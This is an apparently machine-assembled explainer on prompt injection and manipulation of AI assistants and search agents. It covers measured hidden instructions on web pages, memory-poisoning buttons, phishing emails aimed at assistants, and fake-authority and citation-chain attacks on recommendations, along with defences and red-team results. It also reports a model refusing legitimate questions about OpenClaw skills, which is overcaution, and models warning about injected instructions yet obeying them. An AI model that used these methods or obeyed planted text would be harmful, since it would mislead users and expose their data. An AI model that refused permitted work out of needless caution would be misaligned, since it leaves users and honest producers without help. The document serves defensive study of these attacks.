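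What an injected instruction can do depends on what the software lets the model do. A Bayesian filter could only calculate a score. Bouncer's model only decides whether a post matches the user's rule. If it judges posts one at a time, an instruction hidden in a post can at worst change the decision on that post. An assistant that summarises an inbox might leave out a warning, and one that can also send mail might forward private messages to a stranger.

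A filter can't ignore every instruction in the material it reads. AI Inbox, for example, is supposed to find requests such as "please return this form by Friday" and list them as to-dos. It has to report these requests without obeying them, and it may not be able to tell a forged request from a real one.

### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how common these instructions are. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection across 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Targeted searches of two services that scan internet servers added 3,312, for a total of about 15,300 instructions on 2,042 hosts (a host is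 roughly one website).

The count is a lower bound. The search could find only known phrases, mostly in English, so it missed disguised wording and instructions inside images. Common Crawl has few pages that require a login, which excludes most social media. A website can also send Common Crawl a clean page and show its instructions only to visitors it recognises as AI agents.

Most of the instructions were copies of one another. The researchers grouped them into 363 templates, and 54 of these accounted for 95% of the cases. One template, which instructs the model to repeat a fixed text forever, appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of the total.

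About 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments in the code, descriptions written for search engines, and the headers that a server sends before the page. Most of the others were in the displayed part but concealed, often as text the same colour as its background. When the researchers opened the live pages in January 2026, they found only 236 instructions that a person could see.

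The researchers also sorted the instructions by purpose. Some had more than one, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replacing the task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
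| Manipulating reputation | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues classed disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must have had instructions of both kinds. Many of the supposed attackers were therefore probably website owners trying to stop companies from copying their pages. A user's assistant may still receive the same instructions when it opens one of those pages, and give her nonsense instead of a summary.

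Attempts to manipulate reputation were less common and came from few sources. They included 1,040 instructions to promote a product or other content, 502 to write only positive reviews, and 542 to cite the page as an authority. Nearly all of the 542 came from a single website.

Few of these website owners seem to be in an arms race yet. About two thirds of the pages that the researchers could find in an archive from a year earlier already contained an instruction. An owner who leaves an instruction in place for a year may not be checking whether it works. Spammers, by contrast, adapted to Hotmail's new filters within a week.

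### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues then chose 100 different instructions at random and had 13 language models summarise pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four versions, for a total of 5,200 runs.

| What the model received | Followed the instruction | Failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| A structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
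| The page's code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The server's full response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models given plain text followed the instructions most often, 8.0% of the time. The other groups of models followed them 2.4% to 3.4% of the time in plain text.

Plain text is riskier because the conversion removes clues that a sentence was hidden. The page's code may show that a sentence is white on a white background, but the conversion deletes the colour and keeps the sentence, so the model receives it as ordinary text. The three versions that keep the page's structure also keep such clues.

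Some of the low rates reflect failed runs, because code makes a page much longer and some models reached their length limit before they could answer. Excluding those runs raises the rate of obedience for the page's code only from 1.1% to about 1.4%, so structure still seems to help models resist. But small models had the most trouble with long pages and were also the most likely to obey, so the real advantage may be smaller.

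The two closed commercial models pointed out 25.1% of the instructions, and the small models pointed out 4.8%. In six runs, a model warned about the instruction but followed it anyway.

### More attempts, but mostly crude ones

Google also searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. It looked for common injection phrases, had Gemini classify the matches, and had people check the results. Many of the instructions were pranks, such as an order to change the assistant's tone. Some website owners asked AI systems to add useful context to their summaries, and others tried to get assistants to promote their businesses. One site contained instructions meant to lure AI agents to a page that never finished loading.

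Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and some instructions to delete the files on a user's computer. Most of these looked like experiments or pranks by individual website owners, and few used the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. But the number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so the increase could represent a handful of pages or thousands. The company expects more and better attacks because hijacked assistants can now do more for an attacker and attackers can use AI agents to automate their work.

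Both searches produced many false alarms. Most of Google's initial matches were research papers, blog posts and other material about prompt injection, and Khodayari and colleagues rejected 57% of their matches from Common Crawl. An AI filter that removed every page with a suspicious phrase would hide much of the writing about prompt injection.

### Buttons that write to the assistant's memory

Many assistants now store facts about their users and draw on them in later conversations. Microsoft found companies trying to add their own entries to this memory through buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the reader's assistant with a request already filled in. It asks for the summary the reader expects, but also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, it may favour that company weeks later, when the reader asks about something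 else.

Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies, in 60 days of links from email traffic. All 31 were real businesses, including health and financial services, and one sold security products. Free software made the buttons easy to add to a website. Microsoft counted attempts, not successes, and wrote that their effect varied between assistants and over time. It could no longer reproduce several behaviours previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot.

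A stored preference is more valuable to the company than a well-written page, which has to compete again for every question. The instruction to store it also gets around one of the main defences against injection. An assistant that carefully separates the user's instructions from the text of web pages will still accept this one, because it arrives as the user's own message. Users can check their assistant's saved memories and delete entries they don't recognise, but they first need some reason to look.

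### An email for two readers

*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a phishing email, described by the security company Barracuda in October 2026, that targeted both the recipient and the recipient's assistant. The email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters based on sender reputation. It carried a password-protected attachment, which mail filters have trouble inspecting, and included the password in the message. Opening the attachment would lead to stolen login details or malware.

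The same email contained hidden text meant for an AI assistant. If the recipient overlooked the message, the assistant might describe it as legitimate or urgent in its summary and send the recipient back to it. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. It also described an email with a hidden instruction to add a false task to the summary. The task was to change a supplier's payment details, so that an employee would send money to the attacker.

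Phishers also still use the older kind of hidden text, which misleads a filter without giving it instructions. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) summarised a Barracuda finding that more than a million phishing emails contained hidden harmless text. This is much like the good-word attack that Lowd and Meek studied, except that the reader can't see the added words.

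Job applicants have a similar reason to hide text, since an employer's software may read a CV before a person does. Barracuda described a CV with a hidden instruction to give the candidate full marks, and Khodayari and colleagues found 48 instructions that promoted job candidates. Some application forms also contain hidden instructions, meant to catch applicants who let an AI agent fill in the form.

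In July 2026, a man representing himself in a Connecticut court filed a motion in which he had hidden an instruction, in tiny white text, for any AI model reading it to agree with him. Mike Masnick (2026) reported on Techdirt that the judge noticed and ordered the man to explain why he should not face sanctions. The man hid more text in his later filings. At the hearing, he said he had been auditing the court's AI systems because some of his requests had come back with only the word "DENIED", and he wanted to know whether anyone was reading them. Earlier that year, a Brazilian labour court had fined lawyers for hiding instructions in a filing.

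These cases came to light because someone noticed the hidden text, so they are weak evidence of how often it goes unnoticed. They also show the risk of judging a document by its summary. A judge who reads only the summary can't see the white text, and the opposing party can't see it either, so they have no chance to object.

### Taking the instructions out

The simplest defence is to remove hidden text before the model receives it. Barracuda recommended deleting hidden elements and invisible characters, which would stop most of the instructions Khodayari and colleagues found, since about 87% were not visible to people. The filter has to work out what the page would look like, because the words alone don't show whether they are hidden. It may also delete useful material, such as a description of a picture for blind readers. If every assistant removed hidden text, producers could put their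 instructions in visible text near the bottom of a long page, where few people would read them.

Giving the model a structured version of the page avoids some of these losses. In Khodayari's test, structured snapshots reduced obedience to hidden instructions almost as much as the full code did, with far fewer failures. Microsoft uses a related method called spotlighting, which marks untrusted material so the model can tell it apart from the user's request, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

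Marking the material helps only if the model acts on the marks, so developers also train it to do so. They show it pages and emails with planted instructions and reward it for continuing with the user's task. The training has to be selective, because a model that learned to ignore every request in an email couldn't turn a user's emails into a to-do list.

Some products add separate programs that check the model's work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes two such layers. One inspects incoming material for text that looks like an injected instruction, and the other inspects the model's planned actions and blocks dangerous ones. Bowers had warned that combining several spam filters would add little protection because they relied on the same clues. Anthropic's layers examine different things, so an attack that gets past one is less likely to get past the other.

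The last defence is to require a person's approval, which Barracuda recommended for payments and changes to a supplier's details. This can stop a bank transfer, but only if the person checks more than the assistant's summary. An employee who sees a supplier's new account number only in the summary may well approve the change.

Human approval and checks on actions give an AI filter much less protection, because the damage may not involve any action. If an injected instruction makes an assistant leave one dehumidifier out of its recommendations, the user gets a worse recommendation, but there is no payment to approve and no dangerous command to block. Protection then depends on cleaning and marking the material the assistant reads, and on training the model.

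### What the developers measured

Anthropic had Gray Swan, a security company that runs public prompt injection competitions, test its models. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models and tried them in 37 scenarios. An attack succeeded if it led the model to do serious harm, such as sending out private data or making an unintended payment. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

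| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The comparison is not perfectly even because Claude had its standard safeguards but none made specifically for prompt injection, while Anthropic believed that other companies' models ran as the public receives them. In some tests, Claude's safeguards also passed the task to an older model, but that model did about as well as Fable 5.1, so this doesn't explain the low rate.

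Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when it operated a computer through the screen. In that setting, 4.1% of attackers would succeed within 15 attempts, compared with 0.0% when it used other software tools.

According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections, so about one in 35 succeeded. This doesn't show that GPT-6 Sol is less secure than Claude, because OpenAI and Anthropic used different tests.

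These tests also measured serious harm or general obedience, not biased summaries. A model that refuses to send someone's private messages to a stranger might still describe a product a little too favorably after reading an instruction to praise it.

### Whether anyone can fix it completely

In December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection might never be fully solved. Programmers dealt with a similar weakness in databases by sending commands and data separately, so that a database never runs a customer's name as a command. Language models have no such separation. Training makes a model less likely to mistake data for commands but cannot rule this out.

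However, assistants have become much better at resisting hidden instructions in tests. Nestaas and colleagues strongly influenced Bing with hidden instructions in 2024, but such instructions almost never worked on the newer search agents that Chen and colleagues tested. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 as it operated a computer through the screen worked 17.8% of the time on the first attempt, and that even with safeguards the rate reached 57.1% by the 200th. Later that year, Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. These were different tests, so the figures don't measure a single trend, but they all suggest improvement.

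Even a test with no successful attacks covers only the attacks that testers tried. Anthropic commissioned a test of an automatic safety check in its programming assistant, Claude Code, and no attack succeeded in 720 runs. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for Claude Code and succeeded about 60% to 80% of the time, though in a small sample. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security vendor PromptArmor, also reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

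Low average rates can be misleading for another reason. If a phisher emails a million people who use the same assistant, a success rate of 0.1% means that about one attack in 1,000 works, not that a given email will fool 1,000 of the assistants. An attack that works once may work in most of those inboxes. The phisher would therefore test many versions on a private account and send only the one that succeeded. Lowd and Meek's attackers needed a few thousand test messages to find good words, and a search of that size might be worthwhile against a filter with millions of users.

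But the assistant's maker can watch for such tests. Repeated attempts from one account are suspicious, and the company can retrain the model on the attacks it catches, as Hotmail did with its spam filter. Retraining helped keep spam tolerable but didn't stop it. A similar outcome seems likely for hidden instructions. OpenAI is probably right that some will always work, but attackers should have a harder time finding each new one, and each should stop working sooner.

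The search may still be worth the trouble for a phisher who could steal thousands of dollars, but it probably won't be for a company that sells dehumidifiers, especially since an obvious order to the model can embarrass the company if anyone finds it. The company could instead publish visible but false evidence that its machine is the best, which contains no order for a defence to detect.

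## 2026: Fake authority and fake agreement as ways to win a recommendation

Suppose the maker of a mediocre dehumidifier publishes a fake test report from an engineering institute on one website, a glowing review on a second and a friendly forum thread on a third. None of these pages contains instructions for the search agent, so training the model to ignore instructions in web pages doesn't protect it. Developers can't train it to ignore claims about dehumidifiers too, because the user asked for that information. The model has to judge whether the claims are true, often using only the pages themselves.

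### Hidden orders and planted evidence

Chen and colleagues built a test system called SearchGEO to compare planted evidence with hidden instructions. They wrote 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. One asks about supplements for type 2 diabetes. For each question they invented a product or service for an attacker to promote, such as a supplement that supposedly controls blood sugar. The search agent received real Google results, with attack pages replacing the first result or the first three. Thirteen models answered every question once with clean results and once under each of six attacks.

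| Attack | What the agent finds | Average success rate | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | A neutral page with invisible text that tells AI systems to recommend the product | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false fact | The same page, but the invisible text reports an invented finding | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Misleading snippet | A search extract that praises the product, for a page that never mentions it | 1.2% | 4.5% |
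| Forged authority | One page that imitates an institution or an expert | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Fake agreement | Three pages of different kinds that recommend the product without citing one another | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Authority with a citation chain | A fake authority, a review that cites it and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

An attack succeeded if the answer recommended the product, even with a caution such as "consult your doctor". With clean results, no model recommended any of the invented products.

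Gemini 3 Flash obeyed the hidden instructions in only 2.3% of cases, but it recommended the product in 18.2% of cases when the same invisible text made a false claim instead. The last two attacks had an unfair advantage because they also removed three real results from the list. Forged authority replaced only one result but still worked far more often than any attack that used hidden text.

The success rate over all six attacks ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude flagged some of the results as looking coordinated and based its answers on the rest. GPT-5.4-mini, at 0.8%, searched only 1.4 times per question on average, which suggests that it relied mostly on what it had learned in training. Attacks on DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded 9.1% of the time, even though it searched 4.9 times per question.

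Cheaper models tended to do worse than more expensive ones from the same company. 12.5% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 20.1% against DeepSeek V4 Flash, so someone on a cheap plan may get an assistant that is easier to manipulate without knowing it. All these models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may rank differently. However, in Kong and colleagues' later test of rewritten product pages, Claude Sonnet 5.5 again resisted much better than Gemini 3.6 Thinking.

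The citation chain's success also varied by subject. It worked in 65.7% of consumer technology cases, 42.0% of legal cases, 23.1% of health cases and 18.2% of finance cases. Models may have learned the standard medical and financial advice well enough to detect when a page departs from it, but there is no standard advice on which password manager or dehumidifier to buy.

### Damage short of a recommendation

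An attack can influence an answer without getting the product recommended. Chen and colleagues had a model score each answer from 0 (matches a reference answer) to 1 (fully adopts the attacker's claim). They then subtracted the score of the answer the tested model gave to the same question with clean results. Among the citation-chain attacks that failed, 15.0% still raised the score by at least 0.3. For example, the user might read that the invented supplement is one option among several, with the usual treatments moved further down.

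A model that wasn't told whether there had been an attack also scored how credible each answer looked. Answers that recommended the invented product averaged 0.39, compared with 0.79 for the others. Using a model to judge answers might therefore catch many of the bad ones before the user reads them. The judge should probably be a different model from the one that wrote the answer, because on consumer technology, models that had been fooled by an attack gave their own answers 0.61 on average, while the outside judge gave them 0.30. The outside judge was GPT-5.4-mini, one of the hardest models to fool, so a weaker judge might do worse.

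Warning the models in advance helped only partly. Chen and colleagues told three of the more vulnerable models to treat web text as potentially hostile, rank sources by quality and look for two or three independent ones before accepting a claim. The attacks' overall success rate fell from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7, but only from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. In the citation chain, the attacker supplies the several sources that the warning tells the model to look for, and on Gemini this attack worked about as often with the warning (68.2%) as without it (65.9%).

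### Why three websites beat one website three times

In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, Chen and colleagues varied the number of attack pages. Fake agreement succeeded 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same forged authority page two or three times made almost no difference. Moving three attack pages between the top, middle and bottom of the results also made no significant difference.

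Counting separate sources is usually sensible. Suppose a reviewer is three times as likely to praise a good dehumidifier as a bad one.

- One good review multiplies the odds that the machine is good by 3.
- Three independent good reviews multiply them by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.
- Three good reviews that all depend on one person's opinion multiply them by only 3.

A language model doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but the results look as if it treats three websites as three independent sources. The model can tell that three copies of the same page are one source, but the text may not reveal that one company wrote three different pages under different names. Spammers exploited a similar weakness when they used their own accounts to vote that their mail was not spam.

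The citation chain was the most successful attack on average, although it should be easier to see through. Its review and forum post openly depend on the fake authority, so a careful reader would count the three pages as one piece of evidence. Chen and colleagues think most models need both agreement and a page that looks authoritative before they will recommend something unfamiliar.

Repetition may work better in customer reviews. *ANTIDOTE* (2026), a study of AI agents that recommend products, warns that repeated reviews with no detail about the product can still distort its ranking. People expect a popular product to have hundreds of short, similar reviews, so repetition can pass for many satisfied customers. The study's proposed defence groups together claims about a product's features, which limits how much the agent gains from reading the same claim again. A seller could respond by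 having each fake reviewer praise a different feature.

### Getting into the search results

The main limit of Chen and colleagues' study is that the attacker's pages were already in the search results. On the live web, an attacker has to get them there. Suppose each of three fake pages has a 20% chance of appearing for a given question, independently of the others. With Gemini 3 Flash's success rates for fake agreement, the attack works out as follows:

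- Exactly one page appears: 38.4% × 0.39 = 15.0%
- Exactly two appear: 9.6% × 0.55 = 5.3%
- All three appear: 0.8% × 0.77 = 0.6%

The attack would succeed about 21% of the time instead of 77%. An attacker could publish more pages to raise that rate, but a large network of sites is easier for a search engine to detect.

Google's spam policies for web search forbid several of the methods such a network would need, including mass-producing pages that add no value and setting up groups of sites to hide how many such pages there are. They also forbid buying an expired domain to exploit its old reputation, for example by selling medical products on a site that once belonged to a medical charity. Offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results. According to PPC Land, Google clarified on 15 May 2026 that the existing rules also apply to AI answers in its search.

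A search engine is well placed to enforce such rules because it can examine a site once for all its users, whereas a search agent has to judge the pages again for each question. But a search engine can't easily demote a popular forum page because of one planted comment, since that would bury the honest comments too.

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies attackers who take this route. The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics, such as dating apps and cancelling an internet service, through three open-source agents that write reports from many searches. The agents kept finding the same few pages on Reddit, YouTube and other sites where anyone can post. For each topic, the researchers chose the page that an agent found most often and added to its search extract about 13 words promoting an invented business or product.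 They changed only what the agents received and put nothing false online.

The agents found the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the agent. When they did, 38% to 51% of the reports named the invented product, or 22% to 37% of all reports. A report could name a product without recommending it, but one described a nonexistent Mexican restaurant as "highly recommended". When the agents received whole Reddit threads, with a longer false passage at the end, the product still appeared in 30% to 53% of the reports for which they had found an altered thread.

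Current commercial agents would probably show lower rates. The test agents ran on GPT-4o mini, an old model, and the researchers picked topics on which people often consult forums. Testing commercial agents would have required posting false text on real websites, so the researchers instead counted the sources those agents cited. Sites with user posts made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and only 0.4% of those from OpenAI's equivalent. An attack through Reddit therefore seems much more likely to work against Google's agent.

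An agent can avoid the attack by ignoring every site with user posts. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, a model's rating of the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, though they doubted that the rating captured the value of first-hand experience. A filter that removed awkward writing would tend to delete honest posts and keep the advertisements, because the planted text was more fluent than real people's posts.

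### Invented products on the live web

Unreliable pages can mislead search agents even without a deliberate attack. For *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined 8,933 highly ranked search results and classed 4.3% as content farms or similar sites. They also asked an agent 1,000 health questions with and without web search. Searching changed the yes-or-no answer in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

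In their main experiment, Dong and colleagues added one unreliable page to real search results and tested 17 models. The highest attack success rate was 90.5%, for a simple agent built on GPT-4.1-mini. They kept only test cases that had already worked on another agent, so this is a poor estimate of how often such a page would succeed in practice. False claims that were hard to check were the greatest threat, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' results.

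As a test, BBC reporter Thomas Germain published one page on his own website naming himself the best hot dog eater among technology journalists. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, as Germain explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a page that put her first, but the AI answer still named Germain. He thought this was probably because other pages repeated his claim, including his own BBC article calling it false. This is consistent with separate sources counting for more, though it is a single case. The subject was also so obscure that there was no real evidence to compete with the hoax.

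In March 2026 China's state broadcaster, CCTV, showed an industry insider promoting a fake wristband, the Apollo-9, with GEO software bought from an online shop. The software produced reviews by customers and experts who didn't exist. According to China Media Project (2026), a popular chatbot was recommending the wristband within hours, and several were doing so three days later. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reported that a chatbot also recommended it to users who asked for smart wristbands, so it was competing with real products. Its advertised features included "quantum-entanglement sensors", so it didn't have to be plausible to be recommended. CCTV arranged the demonstration for a programme that exposes dishonest businesses and had good reason to show an attempt that worked, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how often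 such attempts fail.

Three-month subscriptions to such services in China cost about $520 to $4,765. If a seller makes $40 on each dehumidifier, the cheapest subscription pays for itself after 13 extra sales. One provider told CCTV it had served more than 200 clients in a year. The founder of a GEO company said that businesses hope their rivals won't do this while doing it themselves. Nestaas and colleagues found the same prisoner's dilemma in their experiments.

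Sellers also seem to be planting posts on real forums. The moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and longevity, accused companies that sell peptides and hormone treatments of posting there to influence chatbots, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. Zhang and colleagues then estimated what such posts could achieve. They asked one of their agents 460 questions about supplements and inserted a recommendation for a compound that doesn't exist. The altered text reached the agent in 99 cases, and the agent's report named the compound for 46 of the 460 questions (10%).

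The moderators responded by banning new standalone posts on these subjects and moving discussion to weekly threads, according to TechSpot. The ban also applies to genuine users who want to start a thread about a peptide's side effects.

### The cost to honest newcomers

A model can also resist attacks by treating anything unfamiliar as suspect. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which never fell for an attack in the main test, did this in a smaller test about OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people extend with add-ons called skills. Chen and colleagues asked models which skill to install for ten important jobs, such as running a payroll or booking travel, and gave them real search results with no attack pages. Claude gave no useful answer to any of the ten questions, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its skills altogether, though both are legitimate.

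GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten questions sensibly, and it had fallen for only 0.8% of the attacks in the main test. But when three fake pages agreed on a skill that didn't exist, it recommended the skill every time and supplied the command to install it, while Claude refused every time. GPT-5.4-mini may have resisted the attacks in the main test by relying on its training, which would have been little help with a question about new software.

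Ten questions about one product are weak evidence for a general claim. Claude didn't reject anything legitimate in three similar questions about another assistant, Hermes Agent, or in eight about other developer tools. It also didn't reject OpenClaw in four questions that asked for a less risky skill, such as one that reports flight prices but can't book a flight. Claude may have been cautious only about OpenClaw, and only for jobs where a bad skill could do serious damage.

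New producers still have reason to worry, because an honest launch can look like fake agreement. For example, a small company might bring out a good dehumidifier and have its own website, a favourable review in a trade magazine and a forum thread by an early customer. All three pages are recent and positive, and the company was unknown last year. A model that treats this pattern as suspicious will reject some honest companies along with the fakes.

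Suppose search agents come across 50 unfamiliar dehumidifier brands in a year, 5 of them fake. A cautious model rejects 90% of the fakes and 30% of the honest brands.

- Fakes rejected: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5
- Honest brands rejected: 45 × 0.3 = 13.5

Three out of four rejections are false positives, although the model classifies most brands of each kind correctly. The shopper is unlikely to notice, because the remaining recommendations will be well-known machines that work.

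Chen and colleagues recommend checking where claims come from and whether the sources are really independent. This is fairer to newcomers than distrusting every unfamiliar name, but it takes more work for each question, and some legitimate products have only one independent review. A new email sender can build a reputation with small mailings, but a new manufacturer needs customers before it can collect independent reviews. It will get fewer customers if assistants wait for those reviews before recommending its machine.

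## 2024–2026: Who decides what an assistant lets through

If a search agent rejects an honest new brand of dehumidifier because its launch reviews looked planted, the manufacturer cannot look up the reason. When EasyList hid something by mistake, anyone could read the list, find the faulty rule and ask a volunteer to change it. ChatGPT and Gemini have no such list. Their recommendations depend on the model's training, the search index behind it, the rules of the company that runs the assistant and the user's own instructions.

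### What an outsider can inspect

| Layer | What it affects | What an outsider can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Which brands and sources the model already knows | The model itself, if anyone can download it; otherwise only its answers |
| Search index | Which pages the model can find | Ordinary search results, if the index also serves a public search engine |
| Provider's rules | Which results reach the model, and any standing instructions about them | Mostly just the links in the answer |
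| User's instructions | What the user wants it to prefer or leave out | Nothing, unless the user shares them |

Even a downloadable model is much harder to read than a filter list. It consists of billions of numbers rather than readable rules, so a dehumidifier manufacturer can only test pages on it and see what it recommends. *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users of a closed model can't check whether the provider has adjusted it to favour one product. *Advertising in AI systems* (Wu and Bao, 2025) adds that answers vary with the wording of the question and between runs. A regulator may therefore be unable to reproduce an answer that broke the rules.

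Researchers can partly separate the effect of training from other influences by asking an assistant the same question with web search off and then on. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) collected 19,200 answers from three AI search services this way to measure how a brand's popularity relates to how often the services mention it. If a brand regularly appears only when search is on, it probably came from the retrieved pages. But this comparison can't show whether the index or the provider's rules selected those pages.

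Another method is to publish test articles and see how soon assistants cite them. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) first recorded which websites ten AI search platforms cited most. They then wrote matched articles on obscure topics and posted them on some sites that a platform cited often and others that it cited rarely. Articles on the often-cited sites appeared in answers sooner. The best result on a rarely cited site took 20 posts, and a blog that the researchers hosted themselves got no citations within a week, even after 40 posts. A platform's citation patterns therefore work somewhat like a filter list that outsiders have to reconstruct by experiment.

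### How concentrated assistants and their sources are

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, 49% said they used AI chatbots, according to The Next Web (2026). Among all adults, 44% used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot and 14% Meta AI, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). About nine in ten chatbot users therefore used ChatGPT, but many of them also used another chatbot.

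Commercial estimates of ChatGPT's market share differ widely. One was below half in June (Hale 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*), while another was over 81% of sessions across six chatbots in September (EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026). Both could be roughly right if the first counts users rather than sessions. Someone who opens ChatGPT 50 times a month and Gemini once is one user of each, but ChatGPT gets 50 of the 51 sessions. Sessions are the better guide to how much material one company filters.

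Concentration is harder to measure for search indexes, because an answer links to pages without naming the index that supplied them. Google is in a strong position. An American court ruled in August 2024 that it held a search monopoly, and under a deal announced in 2026, Gemini powers some of Apple's AI features, according to The Current's *The AI Effect, Part 3* (2026). So two assistants with different names can depend on the same company. *The challenge of AI encroachment into online search and advertising* (2025), a paper from the think tank Bruegel, argues that search engines improve as more people use them, which tends to produce a single winner. AI models don't have this advantage yet, though providers could gain it by learning from their users' data. Users might therefore have a real choice of assistants while most of them search the same index.

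Assistants also take a large share of their citations from a few websites. Liu and colleagues asked each platform 120 questions in March 2026. The 20 most cited sites received 20.5% of DeepSeek's citations and 70.8% of those from Wenxin, an assistant made by the Chinese search company Baidu. The other eight platforms fell in between. The table adds figures from two other studies, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) and *Don't Measure Once* (2026). The Gini index is 0 if every cited site gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a single site gets nearly all of them.

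| Assistant | Citations going to its top 25 sites (*Synthetic Sources?*) | Gini index (*Synthetic Sources?*) | Gini index (*Don't Measure Once*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29.9% | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Gemini | 27.9% | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Perplexity | 31.6% | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Copilot | 15.6% | 0.49 | – |
| Google AI Mode | – | – | 0.78 |

The studies asked different questions, so the two Gini columns aren't directly comparable. In *Synthetic Sources?*, 72% to 88% of the cited sites had only one or two citations. A small website can therefore be cited occasionally, but it is unlikely to be cited often.

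Clustering can be reasonable, since a few sites may be the best sources, but it looks more suspicious when the provider owns them. Baidu's Wenxin gave 24.4% of its citations to Baidu's own sites, 13.7 times their share on other platforms. ByteDance's Doubao gave 25.9% to ByteDance's sites, 13.5 times their share elsewhere. This needn't be deliberate, because a company's index may cover its own sites better than its rivals' indexes do, but the effect on producers who publish elsewhere is the same.

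### What publishers' licences buy

Providers pay some publishers to license their articles. Unlike a paid exemption, a licence earns the publisher money, but it could still affect ranking. If an assistant can read a licensed magazine in full but other magazines block its crawler, it will probably rely more on the licensed one, even if the contract doesn't cover ranking. Wu and Bao also describe "paid visibility", in which a publisher pays for an assistant to favour its work. They don't consider such deals inherently harmful, because a research assistant might become more credible by using a good publisher's catalogue.

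There is little evidence on whether licences change what assistants cite. An analysis by the public relations software company Muck Rack found that Gemini cited Reddit and YouTube most, according to The Current. This may reflect favouritism, since Google owns YouTube and has a data-sharing deal with Reddit. But Liu and colleagues found that Reddit also ranked first on Grok, which belongs to a competitor, so Reddit may just be useful for the kinds of question people ask. A better test would compare the change in a publisher's citations after its licence began with the change over the same period for similar publishers without one.

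### Advertising in the assistant

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for logged-in American adults on its Free and Go plans. The company promised that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" (OpenAI 2026). By 31 August the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic study of how providers combine advertising and subscriptions.

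*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares what the companies state about their ads. ChatGPT's ads appear, labeled, below the answer, and OpenAI chooses them through an auction that takes relevance into account. Microsoft also puts ads below Copilot's answers, and uses the whole conversation to choose them. Google can show ads above, below and, in some markets, within its AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of search results. Perplexity abandoned ads in February 2026, according to the marketing agency Deep Marketing (2026), which quotes an executive who worried that users would start to doubt the answers.

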